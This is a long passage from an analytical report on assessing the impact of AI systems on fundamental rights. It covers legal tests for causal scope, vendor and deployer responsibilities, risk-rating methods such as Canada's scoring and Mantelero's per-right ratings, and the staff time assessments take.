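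The causal closeness test ends the assessment at the next independent decision. The two hospitals each report their own 400 rejections, but no assessment records that both rejected the same people. The vendor would have a weak case for claiming that recruiters make the final decision if those recruiters never open the files of applicants the software didn't recommend. This test produces the shortest assessments of the three, but in this example it misses the main harm.

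### A railway in Utah

Courts have applied all three tests to environmental assessments. The main recent American case is the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved an 88-mile line from the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The Board's environmental statement was 3,600 pages long with appendices, but it did not fully analyse the extra drilling at one end or the extra refining at the other. An appeals court cancelled the approval because those effects were reasonably foreseeable. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0.

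Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices of the US Supreme Court, relied mainly on how directly a project causes an effect. NEPA, the 1970 law on environmental statements, requires agencies to assess the "proposed action", which was the railway. A new oil well is a separate project, and in his view it "breaks the chain of proximate causation" even if it is foreseeable. Pollution from the railway itself still counts, including run-off that harms fish many miles away. Kavanaugh added that the Board has no authority over wells or refineries. He also wrote that courts should defer to any reasonable line an agency draws, because the pursuit of remote effects had made projects slower and more expensive.

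Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, reached the same result by looking at what the Board could control. Railways must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so the Board could not lawfully have refused the line because of what others would do with the oil. Studying the refineries would have produced information the Board could not act on. She also noted that an agency with more authority to prevent an effect has a greater duty to consider it.

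Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, the assessment would probably leave out the other hospitals' rejections because they are separate decisions. It could include them under Sotomayor's reasoning, because a hospital is free to turn down a product for its effect on the region's nurses.

In *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Daniel Farber criticises the majority and points out that the Board had no difficulty following the same causal chain when it counted the benefits of an oil boom. A hospital would make the same mistake if it credited the software with shorter vacancies across the region but counted only its own rejections among the harms. Farber would require an agency to discuss any effect that it would be unreasonable to ignore in the decision itself.

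Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) objects that the Court borrowed "proximate cause" from tort law but applied it more narrowly. Under tort law, a landlord who refuses to repair a lock may be liable for a later break-in, even though the burglar chose to commit it. The article also warns that agencies could divide a large project into small ones to avoid review. The Court left some protection against this by accepting that closely connected projects may count as one.

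Cumulative effects, which build up across projects, are the least settled part of this question. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the ruling weakens the analysis of these effects by basing it on an agency's jurisdiction instead of on what the agency can foresee. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed dozens of later decisions in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) and found that agencies won more than 80% of the cases. Agencies still risked losing if they left out obviously adjacent projects or did not analyze cumulative effects at all. The firm, which advises project developers, expects even that risk to shrink because new federal procedures no longer expressly require the analysis.

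The ruling concerns what judges may order under one statute, and Kavanaugh distinguished that from good practice. It does not bind anyone who assesses an AI system under other rules.

The UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had approved six oil wells without counting the emissions from burning the oil. By three votes to two, the court held the approval unlawful because someone would certainly burn the oil and experts could readily estimate the emissions. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which has so many uses that an assessor might be unable to make a meaningful estimate. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national governments should deal with such emissions and that requiring a local council to assess them was disproportionate.

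Among AI systems, software that only screens job applicants resembles the oil, since its vendor knows what customers will do with the scores. A general-purpose model is closer to the steel. But a steelmaker can't see how its product is used after the sale, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can often see how customers use it and can restrict some uses. The company can therefore foresee and prevent more than a steelmaker can.

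### What the hospital can take from the vendor

A hospital knows that half its applicants trained abroad and that its recruiters read only the top 50 files. It does not know how the software treats a foreign diploma. The vendor may know that, but not how many files the recruiters read.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information, so the hospital can reuse what the vendor reports about the system's error rates, known weaknesses and training data. It can rely on the vendor's whole assessment only if that assessment covered a similar case, and a test on office staff at large companies would not be similar enough to hiring nurses. The vendor cannot describe the hospital's own recruitment process, applicants or complaints procedure.

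The article would not cover all five hospitals. A purely commercial clinic that used the same software would generally have no duty to assess it, although its rejections would add to the total.

Nor does the usual exchange of documents reveal total rejection. Bommasani and colleagues could measure it only because pymetrics gave each applicant one identification number across all employers. A hospital can ask its vendor for the equivalent figures before it signs a contract:

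- how many employers in the region use this model or a related one;
- what share of people who applied to three or more of them received no recommendation;
- how long a test result stays on file.

The vendor can answer with totals, without naming its customers or any applicant.

Some facts an assessment needs lie further up the supply chain. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that data, documentation and expertise are often spread over several layers of contracts. The employer remains responsible for the system but may be unable to inspect it. Two hospitals with different vendors may also be less independent than they look. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the monoculture researchers, proposed that outcomes become more alike when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. So a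 hospital should also ask which model its software runs on.

### Assess the use or the model?

European law mostly concerns how systems are used. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) says that the AI Act requires documentation of a system's effects in a specific use, which can be described by its purpose, deployer, subjects, capability and domain. For a hospital hiring nurses, the purpose might be shortlisting, the deployer the hospital, the subjects the applicants, the capability scoring CVs, and the domain employment.

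The pymetrics data support this approach. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately and found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An assessment that pooled the vendor's models would have missed this. The researchers warn that official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to allow the same pooling.

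Assessing the model itself also avoids duplicated work. If a model misreads foreign diplomas, one test by the provider can save a hundred hospitals from looking for the same fault, or from all overlooking it. Only data from many employers can show that some applicants are rejected everywhere. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose that providers work through "what if" scenarios, moving from a broad field such as law enforcement to particular applications such as facial recognition, and check each scenario for breaches of law and effects on rights. General-purpose models need the widest set of scenarios, and choosing among them is hard, which is one reason such models have separate tests for large-scale risks.

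Both levels of assessment are necessary because each can detect a harm that the other misses. The hospital should examine its own posts and applicants, while the vendor calculates total rejection across its customers and shares the result with them. Neither can see the whole labour market. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that public agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access. Counting each vendor's customers would not be enough, because models from one company can differ in whom they reject, and models from different companies can reject the same people.

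### Small shares of a large effect

Total rejection is one of several effects that look negligible, or don't appear at all, in any single assessment. By 2023, more than 60 of the hundred largest US companies used the hiring vendor HireVue, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a long outage there could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

Electricity and water raise the same difficulty. One hospital's screening software uses a tiny fraction of a data centre's power, and no hospital would reject the software because of its power use. Yet Marciniak describes parts of London where a shortage of grid capacity has delayed new housing while data centres compete for connections. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of a planned data centre at Cerrillos to include the centre's effects on the climate. Such effects are best assessed for the whole data centre, because at that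 level someone can measure the total and refuse or change the project.

The same reasoning suggests that the hospital's assessor can follow an effect as long as there is enough evidence for a rough estimate and the answer could change something the hospital does. Beyond that limit, the assessor can report the concern to whoever can act on it. Rejection by all five hospitals falls within the limit. If each hospital interviewed a random tenth of the nurses it would otherwise reject, which would mean 40 extra interviews each, the number of nurses with no interview anywhere would fall from 400 to about 236. The rejected nurses' health ten years later falls outside the limit, because the hospital could not estimate the effect and would do nothing differently if it could.

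## How are severity, reach and likelihood rated?

Once assessors know which effects to follow, they have to decide which of them matter most. The city's welfare software delays 1,400 correct applications a year. If someone connects it to the wrong database, it might also let a clerk read child protection files. The assessor needs a way to compare a frequent harm with a rare one, and a harm to many families with a worse harm to a few. Canada's government adds everything up into one score for the whole system. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has developed a method in which assessors rate each right separately and never calculate a total. (The figures about the city and the other worked examples are again invented.)

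### Severity in human rights practice

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company judges the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and irremediable character. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to the principles, explains these terms. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects, now or later, as when pollution causes illness years afterwards. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least equivalent to their old one. Compensation counts only to the extent that it does this. If the city pays a family its benefit arrears after four weeks, the family recovers the money, but the payment will not get their flat back if the landlord has already evicted them.

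Any one of these grounds is enough to make a harm severe. An error that wrongly separates a child from its parents is severe even if it affects only that family. Delay can also make a harm worse. The United Nations gives the example of a company that unfairly dismisses workers and takes so long to correct this that they have already moved away for other jobs. In the city, a family's high-interest loan grows every week the check continues.

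Being small does not lower the standard an organisation must meet. *Pillar 2*, a page where the non-profit Shift reproduces the official commentary, includes the rule that a small company with severe effects needs measures to match. For example, a start-up with three employees could have severe effects if it sold welfare software to fifty cities.

Ordinary risk management gives severity and probability similar weight. An assessor might rate each from 1 to 4 and multiply the ratings. A fatal error that is very unlikely (4 × 1) then gets the same score as an unnecessary letter that is almost certain (1 × 4). In human rights practice, the fatal error takes priority. According to the United Nations, a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm less priority. An organisation that wants to delay action must consider whether it could still repair the harm afterwards.

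There are good reasons for this order. Multiplying makes sense for someone who bears all the losses and can average the rare large ones with the many small ones, as an insurer does. But a parent who loses a home gains nothing from other applicants' shorter waits. The organisation that estimates the probability also has an interest in a low figure, and rare harms leave little evidence to contradict it. If the city examined 2,000 randomly chosen cases and found no leak of a confidential file, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 670 at 95% confidence, or about 30 leaks among 20,000 applications.

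Taken literally, though, the rule would put any imaginable catastrophe ahead of a harm that happens every week. The UN guide limits this risk by defining severity relative to the organisation's other effects and by using the rule only to set the order of work, so the organisation must still deal with the less severe harms. But the guide sets no minimum probability, and a city with a fixed budget may never get to the harms at the end of its list.

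It helps to consider how long each harm would take to investigate. An administrator can find out in an hour whether the software can open a child protection file, so the city can investigate that severe but unlikely harm at once and still spend most of its time on the stopped payments. A stopped payment may also be a severe harm for a family without savings.

### Canada's single score

In Canada's questionnaire, the 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points and the 41 about mitigation up to 77. The Government of Canada weights each question by the amount of risk it adds or removes. A department's risk points, as a percentage of 169, place the system at one of four levels:

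| Level | Official description | Share of 169 points |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% |
| III | High impact | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% |

The level matters because it determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Suppose that a federal department pays a benefit with the help of software like the city's, and that its answers produce these points:

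| Area | Questions | Maximum points | This department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 24 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The total of 90 is 53% of 169, which is Level III. If the department's answers to the mitigation questions earn at least 80% of the 77 available points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. That would reduce the 90 points to 76.5, or 45%, and move the system down to Level II.

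Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. With 61 it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. The deduction changes the level only for systems near the bottom of a band, such as those with raw scores from 86 to 99, which drop from Level III to Level II.

The deduction also doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the main harm. Questions about consultation carry 10 of the 77 points, and the other 67 concern data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department could therefore score 67, well over the threshold, without earning any points for consultation, and possibly without hearing from any family whose payment stopped.

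More strangely, the risk questions are weighted so that points for impact alone cannot take a system above Level II. The impact area covers rights, equality, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. A department that received full marks in this area and no other points would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". If it instead received no points for impact and full marks everywhere else, it would score 117, or 69%, which is Level III, "high impact".

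No real system would produce either result, because software that can seriously harm people usually handles data about them and scores points in several areas. But less extreme systems can still be ranked in the wrong order. For example, suppose a simple program cancels a disability payment whenever a form arrives late. It uses one date and a fixed rule, so it might get 45 points for impact, 8 for the decision and 29 for everything else. Its total of 82 points is 49%, or Level II. A complex program that uses medical and tax records to choose which leaflet to send might get 10 points for impact, 3 for the decision, 45 for data and 39 for the remaining areas. Its total of 97 points is 57%, or Level III.

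Canada has reason to weight data heavily, at up to 55 points, because bad data make errors more likely and leaked data can themselves cause harm. None of the six areas directly rates likelihood, so the questions about data and the algorithm partly take its place. But the points are interchangeable, so a system with a total of 90 would still total 90 if it scored eight points lower on data and eight points higher on hardship.

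The rule that unknown answers get the lowest score can also change the level. If the department with 90 points could not answer questions that account for six of them, it would score 84, which is just under 50% and therefore Level II, even without any safeguards. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would give staff a reason to find out. The existing rule does less damage if departments take the second questionnaire seriously, since by then they have built the system and should know more about it. The government also tells them to have documents ready to support their answers.

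### A rating for each right

Mantelero set out the alternative in his 2024 article and again in the May 2026 guidance note. Rijo reports that assessors rate each right on a four-level scale, from low to very high, without converting the ratings to numbers or averaging them.

For each right, the assessor rates likelihood by judging how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, which Mantelero calls exposure. They rate severity by judging how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to overcome. The combined template from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan network of data protection officers, has one table for working out likelihood, another for severity, and a third that combines the two into an overall rating for that right.

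Part of the record for the city's software might look like this, where probability means the chance that the harm happens at least once within a year.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Very high: 1,400 cases in the trial year | Medium: 8% of correct applications | High: four weeks without the benefit | Medium: arrears are easy to pay, but families' debts last longer |
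| Non-discrimination | Very high: 19% of single parents delayed, 5% of others | Medium: a fifth of applicants are single parents | High: the burden falls on families with little money | Medium: the city can change the software, but past debts remain |
| Protection of personal data | Low: tests found no access to other files | Very high: a leak could expose every applicant | Medium: payslips and rents | Very high: nobody can recall leaked data |

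Readers can quickly see that the city's payment problem differs from its data problem, and a remedy for one would do little to fix the other.

Unlike the UN guide, where the number of victims is part of severity and large numbers alone can make a harm severe, Mantelero's method counts the number towards likelihood. A grave harm that could reach only nine of the 20,000 families would therefore get a low exposure rating, which may lower the overall rating. How much it does so depends on the last table. An organisation that wants to follow the UN's order of priorities could fill in that table so that very high severity always produces at least a high overall rating.

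Catalonia has the most practical experience with the method. Mantelero led the working group that developed the Catalan version, and the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented it to the regional parliament in January 2025 with four real cases. APDCAT's *Model RIA* describes it as the first such method in Europe to be applied to specific cases. Croatia's data protection authority has since adopted it, according to APDCAT's interview with Mantelero, *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*.

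In October 2026 the Catalan authority turned the method into the free desktop program mentioned earlier. According to Rijo, users enter a description of the system, select the rights it affects, give four ratings for each, list their countermeasures and get a recalculated risk. They can export the result as a PDF or Word file. The program works offline, which may reassure an agency with confidential systems. It does not check whether the ratings are accurate, and the authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

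Article 27 of the AI Act does not prescribe a rating scale, so European deployers could use Mantelero's method unless the European Commission's final questionnaire contains a different one.

### The dispute over adding up

Mantelero objects to adding ratings for different rights into a total, mainly because protecting one right well cannot make up for harming another. The 2024 article illustrates this with credit scoring. If a bank's software turned down women more often than men with the same finances, excellent data security would not make up for the discrimination.

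Mantelero criticises Canada's questionnaire for having no evidence behind its 80% threshold or 15% deduction. Mantelero also objects to adding up scores, as an early version of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, did.

Arithmetic supports the objection. Labels such as "low" and "high" put harms in order but don't show how far apart they are. Suppose one program has a high rating for two rights, while another has a very high rating for one right and a low rating for the other. If the four levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first program scores 6 and the second 5. If they count as 1, 3, 9 and 27, because each level is meant to be three times as bad as the one below, the first scores 18 and the second 28. Whoever chooses the numbers can therefore reverse the ranking without any change to either program.

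Averaging can also make the same system look safer when the assessment is more thorough, because each extra low rating brings the average down. If the city rated 34 rights low and one very high, the average on a scale from 1 to 4 would be 1.09. If it had looked at only four rights, and rated three low and the same one very high, the average would be 1.75.

But someone has to approve or reject the whole system, and a ministry with two hundred systems has to decide which ones to examine first. A total score lets it do that quickly. Canada's government also publishes its trade-offs in advance, so anyone can read how many points each area carries and argue that 52 is too few for impact. With separate ratings, the official who signs the approval makes the trade-off. That official might decide, without saying so, that a high risk to single parents is acceptable because the other ratings are low,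 which is the same offsetting without the published weights. Separate ratings prevent this only if the official has to record which ratings decided the matter and why.

A ministry can also sort its systems by the highest rating given to any right, instead of by a total. That stops a grave harm from being hidden by minor ones, but a single mistaken high rating can then send a harmless system for a long assessment. If an assessor has a 3% chance of wrongly giving any one right a high rating, this would happen to about 66% of harmless systems with 35 rights on their lists. A second person could prevent many of these unnecessary assessments by checking each high rating before it takes effect.

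On balance, the case against a single total is stronger, at least for recording harms. Canada's score would be easier to defend if very high marks for impact put a system in a high level regardless of its other points. That would need one extra rule and no change to the questions.

### Would two assessors agree?

Canada's scoring is less consistent than it looks because it relies on human judgment. Two departments that give the same answers always get the same level, but people have to judge how badly a decision affects a client's health or income. Two officials could disagree about half the questions and both reach 90 points. Near a boundary, a small disagreement can also change the level, because 84 points mean Level II and 86 mean Level III.

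Labels without a total also have a problem, because raters may interpret them differently. The Open Group, an industry body that publishes technical standards, warns that "high risk" for one security analyst means something entirely different to another. This warning comes from practitioners and isn't backed by measurements, but it is plausible, and the people who will rate risks to rights may have less training than security analysts, judging by FRA's interviews. Australian officials who tried out their government's assessment form also had trouble with its risk ratings. Mantelero also warns in a guidance note that EU ethics reviewers may judge very similar projects differently.

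Even "probability" is ambiguous. If each of the 20,000 applicants has a 0.1% chance of losing a home because of a wrongly stopped payment, two assessors can rate the same facts differently. One, thinking of a single applicant, rates the probability as low. The other, thinking of the 20 cases the city should expect each year, rates it as very high. "Exposure" is ambiguous in the same way, because 300 families are a large number but only 1.5% of applicants. An organisation has to define these terms before anyone starts rating.

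*Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, the New Zealand Government's information security advice, recommends defining every category, because people can't rate accurately using only words such as high, medium and low, and readers can't tell how they chose a rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* contains three ways to define severity: a word, such as "catastrophic"; a described event, such as a single death; or a range of numbers, such as one to ten "fatalities and weighted injuries".

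Numbers are the easiest to check, but the last example also contains a trade-off, because someone has decided how many injuries equal a death. For most harms to rights, a described event is the safer choice. The city could define its levels of gravity like this:

- low: extra paperwork, with the payment on time;
- medium: a payment up to two weeks late;
- high: a payment more than two weeks late, or new debt;
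- very high: loss of a home, separation of a family, or serious illness.

The city could define exposure ratings with numbers, for example "high" for more than 1,000 households a year. An outsider with access to the files could then confirm or correct each rating. Mantelero objects to sums and averages across rights, so the objection doesn't apply to these thresholds.

Any organisation can measure how well its own assessors agree. Suppose that two city officials separately rate the gravity of 40 harms and give the same rating to 24 of them, or 60%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each official used "low" 10 times, "medium" 18 times, "high" 10 times and "very high" twice, they would agree on 33% by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

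(0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.4

A kappa of 0 means that the officials agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. With a result of 0.4, the city should not rely on one person's rating to decide how closely to examine a system. If most of the 16 disagreements concern late payments, the officials probably need a clearer line between medium and high.

Canadian departments publish their completed questionnaires with an explanation of the level, so an outside researcher can recalculate the score and ask a second team to answer the same questions from the project description. For European research proposals, Mantelero's note has one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the ethics reviewers, so that a second person reviews the ratings before the EU funds the project.

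### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent and residual risk need separate ratings. If the city keeps paying families during a check, the severity of a wrong flag falls from high to low, but its likelihood stays the same. A manager who saw only the residual rating might end those payments to save money, without knowing that the low rating depended on them.

The inherent rating also shows what happens when a safeguard fails. If the instruction to keep paying doesn't reach the payments office in 5% of cases, 70 of the 1,400 families with correct applications would still go four weeks without money. The city can plan for them, perhaps with an emergency fund, only if the assessment records how serious that would be.

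Canada's deduction blurs this distinction. The department with 90 points has a raw score that measures risk before safeguards, but its system's level is based on the score after the deduction. The level determines which safeguards are compulsory, so a department that reports many safeguards can move to a level that requires fewer. The Government of Canada limits this by ruling that carrying out the compulsory measures does not change a system's level. Only a new questionnaire can change it, but departments can report the measures they have added when they fill in that questionnaire.

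Rating risk separately before and after safeguards avoids this circularity. In the data security part of its template, DPD en xarxa has users estimate impact and probability (the inherent ratings), list their controls, and then estimate both again (the residual ratings), so they have to say what each control changes. Encryption, for instance, makes stolen payslips harder to read, while limiting who can log in makes theft less likely. The city can use the inherent ratings to decide how closely to examine and monitor its software, and the residual ratings to decide whether to switch it on. If a residual rating is much lower than the inherent one, the assessor should ask for evidence that the safeguard works, such as a month of payment records from a trial.

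## How long does an assessment take?

Officials can screen a simple AI use in a few working days. Assessing a system like the city's welfare software takes weeks or months, even if the work totals only 100 or 200 hours. Few organisations have recorded how much time they spent. The most useful records come from pilots in Australia and the Netherlands, and California has published an official estimate.

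These sources measure different things. Staff time is the sum of the hours that everyone works on the assessment, while elapsed time runs from the first meeting to the final approval. If the city's lawyer needs four hours to check the legal basis for stopping payments but has no free day for three weeks, the check adds four hours of staff time and three weeks of elapsed time. Some sources time only the form, whereas others include gathering evidence, legal advice and approval. (The figures about the city are again invented.)

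### Australia's pilot

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets policy on the Australian government's use of AI, tested a draft assessment form with staff volunteers from 21 agencies from September to November 2024. It released the findings on 17 November 2025 and used them to revise the form (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

The draft had 11 sections. In the first three, officials described the purpose and expected benefits of an AI use and rated its main risks. If every rating was low, a senior manager could approve the use and end the assessment there. Otherwise, officials had to complete the remaining eight sections, which covered how they would keep the use safe and responsible and included a legal review.

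According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, the agencies reported 43 use cases. They ended 22 assessments after the first three sections, took 14 further, and did not say which kind they had done for the other seven. They did not finish any of the 14 longer assessments. None got through legal review, and only a handful reached their agency's own governance body.

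The DTA also asked for a survey after each assessment and received 23, from 16 agencies. Completing the assessment form took less than a day in four surveys and one to five days in 16. The whole process took 11 to 20 days in five surveys and was still under way in three, while 11 gave no duration. The survey had a single text box for both answers, which may explain why so many people left one out.

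The survey results make the form look quicker to complete than it is, for two reasons. Thirteen of the 23 surveys covered only the short version. The other ten covered a longer assessment, which nobody had finished, and at least seven of those ten must be among the 20 surveys that reported five days or less.

The surveys also don't show how much work a "day" contained. About half of the assessments involved one to four people, a quarter involved five to nine, and the rest involved ten or more. If four people completed a form in five days, they might have spent four hours on it between them, or 150. The slowest case took over 20 working days and involved the software's supplier and more than 20 officials, including specialists in privacy, law, fraud and cybersecurity. The DTA calls this case an outlier, but it may be closer to what a complicated system requires than the assessments that one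 person completed in a morning.

Legal advice was the main delay in the longer assessments. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* puts the time for this advice at several weeks or more, and longer for complex matters. Some agencies would have had to hire outside lawyers. The form was partly responsible for the delay, because the lawyers wanted to know more precisely what they were signing off. In half of the answers, the manager also asked for further information before approving, and 55% of respondents had to consult a specialist.

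An assessment of a higher-risk use may take one to three months, based on the 11 to 20 days that some agencies reported plus several weeks of legal work. This range is a guess, because no agency completed the full assessment.

Officials had the most trouble with the risk ratings, citing them as a challenge in 43% of surveys. The draft required them to rate each risk after accounting for planned safeguards, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards in one step. The DTA has since decided to focus on inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards. Some large agencies found that parts of the form repeated their existing checks, but they also discovered risks those checks had missed.

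Two results suggest that the time was well spent. In about two thirds of the surveys, officials reported risks that existing processes would not have caught, and in 41% they reported changes to the project. (The 41% matches nine of 22 answers, so one respondent probably skipped the question.) But the officials were judging their own work, and the DTA had no comparison group. Most projects were also at an early stage, when they are easy to change.

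The pilot shows how long easy cases take. Only two of the 43 uses had a high risk rating, and the DTA suspects that some officials rated risky uses as low because they didn't know enough about AI. The pilot was voluntary, so more urgent work often came first. The DTA extended it from two months to three, but agencies often take much longer than that to develop and approve an AI project.

### Five hours of discussion in the Netherlands

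Dutch government organisations use the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA, its Dutch acronym), which Utrecht University developed for the Interior Ministry in 2021. A team meets to discuss the questions and record its answers, so most of the measured time is spent in meetings.

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots by municipalities, provinces, national agencies and one foundation. (FRAIA is the English name for IAMA.) The standard format took five hours, excluding scheduling, a half-hour intake interview and a half-hour evaluation. Between three and 20 people attended each session, so the standard format used between 15 and 100 hours of staff time, depending mostly on how many people attended.

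More people did not always help. Some participants had been told to attend but didn't know why, and others knew so little about the case that they slowed the discussion. But when only the people needed to answer the questions came, there was nobody to challenge their answers. Developers from outside companies were useful for the technical questions, but several found the work very time-consuming and said they would have to charge the client for it. A city that buys its software should therefore budget for some of the supplier's hours as well as its own.

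Five hours was enough in many pilots, and some teams had time left, but in several others it was too short. The method then had 57 questions, which left about five minutes for each. The two organisations that ran the sessions disagreed about whether the limited time was a problem. The advisers from Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, wanted to examine some subjects, such as data quality, more deeply, but often had time only for a general discussion. Their colleagues from Utrecht University thought that each participating organisation should do that work itself after the sessions.

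If the city's team agrees in a meeting that the software may delay single parents more often, an analyst still needs to calculate the delay rates. Five hours is a reasonable figure for the discussion but too low for the whole assessment. Utrecht University designed the method, so it has an interest in a format that busy organisations will accept.

Elapsed time varied much more than meeting time. Most pilots held their sessions on three separate days, and a few did everything in one day. Some organisations finished within a week, while others waited more than a month between sessions and then had to spend time recalling what they had said. Straatman and colleagues recommend leaving one to two weeks between sessions, so three sessions would span two to four weeks.

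Assessments outside the pilots varied even more in length. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined ten completed assessments from five government organisations and interviewed the people involved. The fastest took one week and the slowest a year and a half. Sessions lasted two hours on average, and most organisations held several. How long an assessment took depended on the complexity of the case and how hard it was to bring people from different departments together.

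More time would probably have improved some of these assessments. Four of the ten were of high quality, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The organisations said they lacked the hours and staff for a thorough job, and only one could afford a specialist in human rights law. But Blijden and colleagues report the durations only as a range, so readers can't tell whether the slower assessments were better. Some may have taken longer only because people spent months waiting for a meeting.

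Experience seems to matter too. The six privacy assessments from the same organisations were all reasonable to excellent. Dutch officials have done data protection assessments for years and can consult the regulator's guidance, but they have few examples to follow on other rights. If experience does matter, an organisation's first few human rights assessments will take longer than later ones.

The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, but only five sent documents. Their assessments are probably more thorough than most, because organisations with hasty or unfinished ones had little reason to volunteer.

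The Dutch government published a new version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026, after users had asked for fewer questions. It recommends two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with four to seven people, which takes 20 to 35 hours of staff time. A lawyer will very probably need additional time before the last session to research which rights the system affects and the law on those rights. The guide also advises teams not to hold the sessions just before a delivery deadline.

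### California's 120 hours

Before California adopted its rule on risk assessments, it had to estimate the cost to businesses. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, put the work at 120 hours per business and the average pay at $56.40 an hour:

120 × $56.40 = $6,768

The average gives equal weight to the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), because the economists had no data on how these groups would divide the work. If lawyers did half the work and the other two groups a quarter each, the average would rise to about $67 and the cost to about $8,100.

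The 120-hour figure is often too low for planning because it covers only the work that the new rule adds. Behnke and colleagues reasoned that existing law already makes businesses consider how they might harm consumers, so the rule would only make them organise and record what they know. They describe complete risk assessments as "typically months-long processes involving multiple employees" and say the full cost would be significantly higher, but they don't estimate it. The figure also covers only one assessment per business, though some businesses will need several.

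The number comes from conversations with industry sources, not from timesheets. Behnke and colleagues do not say how many sources they consulted or how much their answers differed.

In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a critique of the study commissioned by the state's Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) accept the official wage statistics as a starting point but object that they leave out health insurance, pensions, other employer contributions and overtime. These add 30% or more to the cost of an hour, which would raise the $6,768 to about $8,800. The objection is sound, because employers pay for more than wages, but it affects only the cost per hour, not the total of 120 hours.

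Genest and Williams also point out an inconsistency. The study's cost estimate assumes that businesses already do most of the work, so the rule changes little, but its benefit estimate credits risk assessments and cybersecurity audits with a large fall in cybercrime. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for the assessments, but the criticism is fair. The inconsistency matters less to a manager who has to find staff for all the work, whichever law requires it. A business that has never assessed its software will need far more than 120 hours, while one that already has a good European data protection assessment may need fewer.

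The final rule requires somewhat less. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency dropped several items, such as the quality of personal information and how each safeguard addresses a particular harm. Some of these items help an assessor judge whether a safeguard works. It estimates that dropping them all cut the hours by 10%, to 108. At the same pay, the cost falls to about $6,100.

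Behnke and colleagues expected reviews, updates and any new assessments after the first year to cost 15% to 30% of the first year's amount annually. If the hours fell in proportion, each business would spend 16 to 32 hours a year on this work. After a material change, California requires a business to update its assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days.

News reports and lobbyists often quote a much larger figure for the same regulations. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses, or about $92,000 each. But this covers the whole package of rules, not just risk assessments. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the total and risk assessments for 13%, or $621 million. The rest comes from rules on automated decisions and changes to existing privacy rules.

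European estimates are even less helpful. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost suppliers €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and human oversight to cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Neither figure includes the fundamental rights impact assessment, because the European Parliament added that requirement later, during negotiations.

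### The hours that the form leaves out

None of these sources gives the total for a thorough assessment of one system. It is possible to estimate it by listing the tasks. Suppose that the city does most of the checks suggested in the section on what an assessment must cover:

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Discussing the questions: six people for five hours | 30 |
| Following 20 applications through the office | 10 |
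| Comparing error rates between groups of applicants | 16 |
| Phoning 100 families whose payments the lottery delayed, at half an hour each | 50 |
| Having two groups of caseworkers judge 100 old files, at 15 minutes a file | 50 |
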